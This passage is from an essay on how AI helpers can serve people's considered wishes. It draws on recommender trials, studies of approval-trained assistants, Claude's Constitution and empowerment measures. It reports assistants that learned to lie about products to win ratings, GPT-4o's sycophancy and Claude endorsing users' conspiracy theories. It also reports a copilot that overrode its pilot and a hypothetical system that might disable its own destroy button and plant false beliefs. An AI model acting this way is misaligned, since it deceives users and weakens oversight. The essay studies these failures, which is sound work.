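Norway changed its law in 2017 so that patients capable of consenting could come off compulsory treatment in the community. *Increased autonomy with capacity-based mental health legislation in Norway* reports interviews with 12 people whose orders ended because of the change. More than two years later, almost all were receiving the same care as before. Since they could now refuse it, this is better evidence that they agreed with the care than anything they might have said while under an order. It isn't conclusive, because some still felt passive after years of coercion, and participants worried about falling ill and facing compulsion again.

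People who no longer have a condition can also compare life with and without it. In 2006, Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues studied people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. Either current patients had adapted to something they would be glad to lose, or former patients had forgotten how tolerable it was. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so a helper can't decide whose opinion to follow based on experience alone.

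### Approval and contentment as tests

When a patient says "I'm glad you did it," a helper can check each possible explanation for her answer in a different way, rather than simply accepting or dismissing what she says.

| Why she might approve | What would help to find out |
|---|---|
| She agrees that it was right | See whether she accepts similar help when she is free to refuse |
| She is grateful for kindness or for the result | Ask separately whether it was necessary and whether she is glad |
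| She fears the consequences of objecting | Have an outsider ask, once the helper has no power over her |
| The treatment changed her standards | Compare her answer with what she asked for beforehand |
| She uses the scale differently | Ask her to rate her earlier life again, or what she would give up to change things |

Few of the studies make more than one of these checks. The "thank you" theory also needs a comparison with similar patients whom doctors decided not to detain, which none of the detention studies can provide. If 63 percent of detained patients approve of their detention, but 80 percent of similar patients left at home would have been just as glad to be left there, the approval is a poor argument for detention. Researchers can't ethically settle this by detaining people at random.

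Even a reliable approval rate would not show whom a helper may overrule. If 63 percent of patients later approve of being detained, a doctor who detains everyone on that basis also detains the 37 percent who don't, and the studies found no characteristic that predicts a patient's later opinion well. A powerful AI might predict it much better. But early satisfaction is linked to later approval, so the AI might also learn that it can win approval more easily by being pleasant in the first week than by intervening only when necessary.

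Contentment is more useful for correcting a helper's pessimism. If disabled people report good lives, a helper should trust their reports over its own guess that they would be better off dead. As with the library ramp, it can believe them and still offer improvements.

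## Trials and records of recommender systems and AI assistants

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned people to a recommendation algorithm that served either their present wants or the wants they endorsed.

The researchers began by showing 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The second rating is a rough measure of a second-order desire. People also rated how likely they were to read the article now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models on these answers to predict how much a new person would actually and ideally want to read ten of the articles, based on her responses to the other 42.

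In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts and then received one recommendation. Some got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. They could accept the recommendation or choose an article drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the ratings would not come only from people who had accepted it.

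Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random recommendations on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Apart from the first row and the payments, the figures are averages on 7-point scales.

| Measure | Actual wants | Ideal wants |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
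| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The study's test statistics imply that recommendations based on people's ideals made them feel better off by about 0.37 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effects on time well spent (about 0.20) and willingness to pay (about 0.10) were small. Even with these recommendations, the average rating for feeling better off was slightly below the middle of the scale.

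The algorithm that served users' ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, based only on what users said they would ideally read. Nobody modeled what users would want if they knew more or had better characters, so the experiment is evidence about endorsed wants, not about extrapolated volition.

It was also a fairly easy test for ideals, because people gave up little to follow them. Among people in the first group who would have received different recommendations, the ideal article scored about 4 points lower than the other on actual wants (52 against 57), but about 15 points higher on ideal wants (65 against 50). The man who spends his evenings on his phone might be less pleased with an algorithm that kept sending him back to his children.

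People's stated ideals and their reports of feeling better off may also reflect what they think they ought to say. Someone who says she would ideally read about saving money may also say that reading about it did her good, and the researchers did not check whether she saved any. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) makes a related point, noting that people often lack access to the processes behind their own intuitive choices, and suggests that algorithms use stated preferences alongside other signals.

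The first group's ratings suggest that people's ideals were more alike than their tastes. Choosing an article for each person, instead of giving everyone the most popular one, raised the score for actual wants by 6.6 points but the score for ideal wants by only 3.2. Perhaps the models were partly learning a common idea of what a respectable person reads. If so, an algorithm that served ideals might show everyone much the same worthy articles, including people who picked up those ideals from their families and never examined them.

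A company's choice between the two algorithms may depend on how it earns money. A company paid per click would lose nearly a quarter of its clicks by serving users' ideal preferences, since the click rate was 40 percent rather than 52. A company that charged a subscription might earn about 19 percent more, if people paid what they said they would. Users were also more likely to believe that a company serving their ideal preferences had their interests at heart.

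Among people who turned down the recommendation but had to read the article anyway, those given an ideal article said they were more likely to read similar ones in future than those given an article chosen for their actual wants. This result is less certain, and it is weak grounds for a helper to overrule people's refusals and wait for them to come round. The researchers had not predicted the difference, it was only borderline significant when compared with the responses of people who had accepted, and it came from a single short article.

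### Rating advice before and after the results

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare an assistant's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess.

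Their main example is a shopping assistant. They score each purchase by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done scores 0.8.

Suppose she needs a television with an 8K screen and the shop has none. If the assistant tells her so, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely says that one of the televisions has an 8K screen, she buys it expecting a score of 1 and gets −1. A rating based on her expectations favors the lie by 1 to 0, while a rating based on the result favors the truth by 0 to −1. In general, if *U* is the value of what happens to her after the conversation, the two ratings follow

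on the spot: the expected value of *U*, given what she believes

in hindsight: the expected value of *U*, given what the world is like.

An assistant can raise the first by helping her or by making her too optimistic. It can raise the second only by helping her, as long as nothing it says affects the rater's information about the world.

To test this, Liang and colleagues gave an assistant a list of three products with their prices and eight features of each. A larger language model played the customer, who could learn about the features only by asking. It decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning the simulated result of the purchase, which the researchers call *hindsight simulation*. They collected 10,000 training examples for each task and used them to train small Llama models that are now old.

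When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, this assistant claimed that two products had an 8K screen when neither did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the products had one. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered value for assistants that recommended restaurants and courses.

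The researchers then tested two of the finished shopping assistants on 200 people, half with each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchases. The researchers counted a return as regret.

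| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would see no real difference between an assistant that served people well and one that left most buyers wanting to return the product. First ratings rose with the value of the purchase for the assistant trained with hindsight. There was no significant relationship for the assistant trained to win immediate approval, so that training seems to have made people's approval uninformative.

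This tests informed preferences in a case about as simple as Fred's diamond. The missing fact was whether a product met a requirement, and everyone could see that it mattered. The researchers also supplied the requirements, and participants were not choosing products for their own homes.

Hindsight simulation is less helpful when advice changes what people want. Liang and colleagues define value by preferences that stay the same, so their argument doesn't cover an assistant that persuades a customer to want whatever the shop has in stock. A rater who saw a simulated Mara content a year later would probably give a high rating to the advice to remove her grief. Someone also has to decide which results to simulate and how far ahead to look. The researchers accept that more complex decisions with long-term consequences will need more adaptable simulation.

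Something similar happened in a product already in use in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), one cause was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the new training produced it anyway.

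### What Claude's users delegated and regretted

People usually bring an assistant problems that have no list of correct answers. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest she cares about. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

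The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and they think each person has to discover her own. They warn that an AI that substitutes its judgment for a user's may disempower her even if its intentions are good. Deferring to an assistant does not count as disempowerment in itself, because people also defer to doctors and parents without losing touch with their values.

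Since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm:

- For distorted beliefs, they looked for false or unjustified claims that the assistant made or supported. A severe case is confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.
- For distorted value judgments, they looked for users who let the assistant decide what was right or wrong. In a severe case, a user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance.
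- For distorted actions, they looked for users who handed over decisions that depended on their values. In a severe case, they do so in many parts of their lives.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. A request like Mara's would therefore fall in the area where an assistant's influence is most worrying.

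These rates are approximate because another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so even rating a moderate case as mild would fall within that margin.

Users usually asked for this kind of help. They would ask "am I wrong" or "what should I do", accept the answer, and come back for the next instruction. Some had the assistant write romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. An assistant that served only users' current preferences would have no reason to hesitate over most of these requests.

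The finding that users gave such conversations more approval than usual comes from a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different answer. Still, if users had noticed the potential for harm and disliked it, they would probably have rated these conversations lower.

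Their ratings differed more when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who had apparently acted against their own values gave much lower ratings than average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

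Users who had apparently come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and most still believed the theories. If asked afterwards, they would probably have said they approved of Claude's help. A later judgment corrects an assistant's mistake only if the person has found out about it by then, as the shoppers did when the researchers told them what they had bought.

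Signs of actual harm were rare. In 0.048 percent of the December conversations, the researchers found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs. They found distorted actions in 0.018 percent, about 1 in 5,600, and no clear case of a distorted value judgment. They regard these figures as lower bounds because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant. Regret was much more common in the shopping study, partly because every buyer learned the result and had to say whether to keep the product.

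The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would encourage such answers. They invented 360 conversations that invited an assistant to take over and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then scored the responses with a *preference model*, which is used to score responses during training and which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting the highest-scoring responses made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The preference model therefore favored such answers less than users' ratings would suggest, but did little to discourage them.

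Randomized trials can show whether people benefit from taking an assistant's advice. *Who's in Charge?* cites two 2025 trials of sustained AI use, one led by Kirk and the other by Luettgau. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to participants' well-being, although those in Luettgau's trial readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### Rules that appeal to reflection

Developers now publish rules for how their assistants should treat users. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) allows users to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it. If she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other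 sources of support.

The standard depends on what the user would endorse, which Claude has to predict. This is easy in the coding case, but harder when a man asks every evening what to text his girlfriend. He may be glad of the help or ashamed of needing it, and he may never have thought about which. The constitution also doesn't specify how long he should reflect or what he should know when he does, so it leaves open whether the standard is closer to endorsed wants or to informed preferences.

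Other passages say that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

But the constitution also tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing. To keep Claude from imposing its own idea of what is good for people, Anthropic has it draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. According to that wisdom, flattery, manipulation and isolation are harmful, and moralizing is disrespectful. This is an outside standard, like Nussbaum's list of capabilities, but a much looser one. The rules therefore combine deferential care with some benefactor-defined care, and Claude must judge how to balance the two.

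OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it publishes these rules partly so that people can understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and can question anything they think unfair. Published rules still state only what a developer intends. Anthropic says in the preface to the online version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from the month before the constitution's January version, so those conversations are not evidence about how well its wording works.

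### Mistakes that somebody else could find

In each case, people outside the system could find out that approval was misleading. Khambatta and colleagues counted readers' choices and also asked how they felt. Liang and colleagues knew which products had an 8K screen. Sharma and colleagues could search the conversations for regret, and OpenAI could examine its own training. Users could also stop using a service they disliked. An AI that humans could not correct might control the records, the questions and the alternatives, so people might never learn that its help was bad for them.

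Developers chose what these systems would serve, so the trials provide little evidence about which reading of people's wants such an AI would adopt. But the result about immediate ratings may apply more widely, because it depends on an incentive that isn't specific to shopping. Any AI that aims at people's approval and can affect what they believe has a reason to mislead them whenever that is easier than helping them. The small models in the study learned to tell lies that a customer would discover as soon as she turned on the television, but a far more capable AI could choose lies that nobody would discover. An AI that cared about what happened to people instead of about their approval would not have this incentive.

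A standard like endorsement on reflection is also safer in an assistant that people can correct. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, partly because training may have left flaws in Claude's values that it cannot see. If Claude misjudges what users would endorse, users can complain and Anthropic can retrain it. An AI that people could not correct could follow the same standard sincerely, but it would be the only judge of what people would endorse.

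## Giving people the means to reflect and choose

A helper could let people reflect for themselves instead of predicting what they would endorse if they did. It would keep them safe, answer their questions, give them time and make sure they could undo what they tried. Mara would then learn for herself how her grief changes, and the helper would not need a model of a wiser Mara.

### The long reflection

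The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested something like this for humanity as a whole, called the *long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions about how to use the universe's resources. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years.

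Ordinary life could go on in the meantime. Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough about where it is heading before each "bold and potentially irreversible action", such as genetically improving human biology. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage from Ord in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*.

A long reflection leaves less for a helper to work out than extrapolated volition does. Yudkowsky's AI would have to predict where humanity's thinking leads and act on it, whereas here real people do the thinking. They can hear one another's reasons, try out ways of living and change their minds. Keeping everyone safe and recognizing irreversible acts is still a lot to ask of the helper, but it does not have to know what an ideal human would want. If people never agree, at least nobody has acted on a wrong guess about what they would have agreed on.

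EA Forum also reports the criticism that nearly eliminating such risks would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space colonization and cognitive enhancement. People were supposed to reflect on those decisions first. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, suggests that improved cognitive ability might aid the reflection. Someone would then have to choose how to improve people's minds before people had finished considering whether to do so.

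A long reflection would also require someone to stop anyone who didn't want to wait. A person who launches self-copying space probes settles part of the universe's future for everyone else, and an AI able to prevent this everywhere would already hold enormous power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* examines how the plan could go wrong in practice, and stagnation is an obvious danger if every large project needs permission. *For A Deep Reflection* defends the general idea without a literal freeze, and reports that Ord never meant it as an exact proposal. On that reading, the long reflection is more a strong presumption against irreversible acts than a period of history.

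### Measuring a person's options

A helper that wants to widen people's options, without guessing which ones they will choose, needs some way to tell whether it is succeeding. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. It is the maximum information that a person's possible actions can carry about what happens later:

*E*(*s*) = max [*H*(*S′* | *s*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*, *s*)].

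*s* is the present situation, *A* is what the person does and *S′* is the later state. *H* is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The first term is how unsure an onlooker would be about the later state before learning what the person did, and the second is how unsure the onlooker would be afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to her actions. If nothing she does affects the later state, the onlooker learns nothing about it from her action, and her empowerment is zero.

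Suppose each action has one definite result. Once the onlooker knows the action, no uncertainty remains, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all *n* reachable states are equally likely, which makes it log₂ *n*. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, explains that empowerment in a deterministic world is therefore the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach.

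Suppose that each month Mara can grieve, take relief that wears off after a month, or remove her grief permanently. She can reach three states, so her empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once she has removed the grief permanently, she can reach only one, and log₂ 1 = 0. Over three months, her total is

never using the permanent option: 1.58 + 1.58 + 1.58 ≈ 4.75 bits

using it in the first month: 1.58 + 0 + 0 = 1.58 bits.

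If the helper never offered permanent removal, she would have two states to choose from and a total of only 3 bits. A helper that maximized her empowerment would therefore offer it and then try to keep her from choosing it. This caution is sensible for a while, but the formula sets no point at which the helper should let her choose it.

### Assistants that increase empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of help with guessing what a person wants. The simulated person was in a small grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. Some assistants inferred the destination from the person's movements, while another tried to increase the number of states the person could reach. These are the results of 100 trials with the person in the middle of the grid, and the averages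 leave out failed trials.

| Assistant | Person got there | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the person's goal worked best when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the destination. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal. The empowering assistant was slower, but it didn't have to guess what the goal was.

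Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft 50 times with each of two AI copilots. One copilot received extra reward for keeping the craft in positions from which random controls could take it to many different places, a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with the other. But when the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept more options open but prevented the landing the pilot was trying to make.

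Later researchers adapted the measure to harder tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues use *effective empowerment*, which is the information carried by the actions a person tends to take, rather than by the mix of actions that would carry the most. They trained assistants for the cooking game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the one based on effective empowerment scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred its partner's rewards and 69 for one that acted at random. It also did best in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. The partner in these tests was a program trained to imitate human players, not a real person.

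Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment puts a lower bound on the average reward a person achieves. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that a person can eventually reach any state. Neither is true of Mara, who cares far more about some outcomes than others and could make a change she can't reverse. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that an AI might stop people from having children because a couple with a child can go to fewer places on vacation.

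*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant writes the next piece of code when it is easy to predict, because writing it would give the programmer little influence over the result. When the next piece becomes hard to predict, the assistant stops and leaves the decision to the programmer. It can learn to do this from existing code, without human ratings.

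Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78 percent preferred the empowering one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the ordinary one's 333, and people accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used a small model that is now old and tested it only on competition-style problems.

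The method works for code because predictable code is usually tedious. Elsewhere in life, a predictable choice can matter a great deal to the person making it. Anyone could predict that a devoted son would write to his mother when she is in the hospital, but he may not want an assistant to send the letter for him.

*Task-State Governance*, a 2026 study of reversibility, had 37 people compare an ordinary AI agent that operates a computer with a system that let them recover from its steps. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to correct mistakes 5.5 with the recoverable system and 4.6 with the ordinary one. They watched the same recorded actions in both cases, so the ratings show that people felt more in control, not that they corrected more mistakes.

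### People who share the same space

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence than with an assistant that moved at random.

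Assistants that increased the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of grids, depending on what they could do. One blocked the bystander's destination by sitting on it. Another left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander more often, in 49 to 96 percent of grids. The rate was highest for assistants that could freeze the bystander, perhaps because her movements interfered with the goal they had inferred.

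Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the earlier kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less, and the researchers had chosen to weight the two people equally. An AI helping all of humanity would also need to decide how much weight to give each person, and no measure of one person's options can determine that.

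### Which options to count

Empowerment treats all states alike, so it can reward a helper for providing options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three moves and might have any of four goals. One assistant blocks all four goals and gives her a board with seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each move she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant disables the switches and lets her reach any goal. She can reach one of the four on her first, second or third move, or none at all, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore block her goals and give her the switches.

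An AI that sincerely wanted humans to have as many options as possible might fill their world with switches. This could belong on Soares and Yudkowsky's list of ways that caring about people can go wrong.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) compare a person with high empowerment to a hiker on a peak, who can take any of many trails down. They prove that such positions help people adapt to an unknown goal if every goal is equally likely. If some goals are much more likely than others, a highly empowered position may not help at all. For example, being on the peak doesn't help a hiker who wants to go home if none of the trails leads there.

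Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore count goals that people can attain instead of states. For each goal *g* on a long list, *C*(*g*) is the chance that a person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is

log₂ of the sum of *C*(*g*)² over all goals.

Squaring each probability gives more weight to reliable options. Four certain goals give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The switchboard would add nothing to the score, since it helps with none of the person's goals.

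Their system also handles permanent choices better. It asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, because the order may be a mistake and waiting preserves the person's choice. But it eventually obeys, since the person could not attain their goal if it never carried out the order. A copilot built this way would therefore let the pilot land. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time, the system asks them to confirm once.

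Somebody still has to write the list of goals. If "choose my wallpaper" appears as a thousand goals, one for each pattern, and "help govern my town" appears as one, the AI will give most weight to wallpaper. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. That would avoid guessing what a particular person wants, but it might leave out things people stopped wanting because they could never have them. Somebody also has to choose how to combine people's power in a formula, including how strongly to protect those with the least. At one setting, no gain to three other people could make up for taking away a person's last bit of power.

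These are value judgments, but people can read a list of goals and notice what is missing, which would be much harder with a model of their ideal selves.

### People who want fewer options

More options are not always better for the person who has them. One reason, which Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for, is that people choose less reliably from long menus. If someone is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option, the best menu has about six items (7.4 − 1). Beyond that, the added mistakes outweigh the benefit of extra choices.

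Some people would rather not decide. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked people whether they wanted influence over an assistant's system prompt, the background instructions that shape its behavior. About 79 percent did, 13 percent did not, and 8 percent wanted only to know how the prompt was designed. Even among those who wanted influence, the most popular choice was to set a few preferences without writing the prompt themselves. One participant didn't want "to act as a developer for the AI".

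A helper can respect this by letting people hand decisions over and take them back. That doesn't help when an option does harm just by existing. If everyone knows that Mara can have her grief removed, her employer may ask why she needs leave. She might be better off if the option did not exist, or if nobody else could find out whether she had it. A helper that counts her options would miss this unless it also considered what other people would demand of her.

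### Who arranges the reflection

People who do their own thinking still depend on whoever provides the information, the teachers and the time. A helper that can predict where each course of study leads could choose a person's conclusion by choosing the course, just as it could steer Mara by choosing her conversations or the small steps it asks her to approve. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that AI assistants could occasionally check in with users to help them reflect. This may be useful, but the assistant would still write the questions.

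Even a well-intentioned system could limit people's ability to reflect and choose. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about each other's behavior if this helped them coordinate. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button for destroying it, because losing its help forever would reduce their power. If it did, people who decided on reflection that they didn't want such a helper would be unable to destroy it.

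One remedy is to have several groups reflect separately, with different teachers and different starting materials, and let them compare results. If the groups reach similar conclusions, the arrangements probably mattered little. If they don't, people can ask why. This works only if no single AI designs every group's program and people who think the whole exercise is biased can leave and set up their own.

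### Power before wisdom

Soares objected that giving people power before wisdom can easily wreck them. This objection applies even if nobody steers them. He pointed out to Christiano that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might permanently commit themselves to one if they had the power. He doubted that a helper could offer power and wisdom in the right ways without some extrapolation of what the recipients would want.

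A helper can address part of this problem by giving people reversible powers before irreversible ones. Suppose a 15-year-old decides that affection is a weakness. The helper would let her spend a year living alone, but would not yet let her delete her capacity for affection. It doesn't have to judge her philosophy to apply this rule, because it would impose the same wait on anyone, whatever their philosophy.

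But the wait has to end, or she never gets the power. If it ends at a fixed age, some people will ruin themselves when they reach it. If it ends when the helper considers her wise enough, the helper has to impose a standard of wisdom, which is the kind of judgment that made idealization suspect. A fixed wait is cruder, but people can argue about its length and vote to change it, which they can't do with the helper's private assessment of their wisdom.

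Reversible choices can also cause permanent losses. After a year alone, the girl may have lost her friends, and she will never be 15 again. She could also use a reversible power to do something irreversible to someone else. So Soares is right that giving people time and options would not keep everyone from ruin. But extrapolation would avoid these losses only if the AI extrapolated correctly, and it could make the same mistake for everybody at once. When people make mistakes separately and at different times, others have a chance to learn from them.

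### Leave, company and a trial for Mara

Mara asked to lose her grief before she had any time to mourn, so a helper taking this approach would start by giving her that time. It could replace her wages for three months, which would cost a powerful AI almost nothing. It could introduce her to people who lost a brother one, five and twenty years ago, including some who still grieve and some who don't. It could also offer her a month's trial without grief before any permanent decision.

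The trial would not be fully reversible. If Mara's family holds a memorial during the month when she feels no grief, she can't attend it again. But if she still asked for permanent removal after her grief had returned, and confirmed her request, the helper should do as she asks, because no imagined version of her could overrule her.

The helper would still make several judgments along the way, and other people could make or check most of them.

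| What the helper would decide | Who else could decide or check |
|---|---|
| How long she should wait | Mara, or the public through a general rule |
| Whether her grief can really return | Independent doctors who examine earlier users |
| What she hears about grief, and from whom | Mara, by finding her own sources |
| Whether anyone is pressuring her | A friend or counselor she chooses |
| When her request is final | A court, under rules published in advance |

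Mara's friends can tell whether she got her three months and whether her grief came back. If the helper instead relied on an idealized version of Mara, her friends could dispute its choices but couldn't easily show that it had her wrong, because they don't know that imagined version of her.

This advantage depends on other people being free to check. If a single AI pays the doctors, runs the court and filters what Mara reads, it could make all these decisions itself while appearing to share them. To actually share them, it would have to let people choose their own doctors and judges, and accept rulings that went against it.
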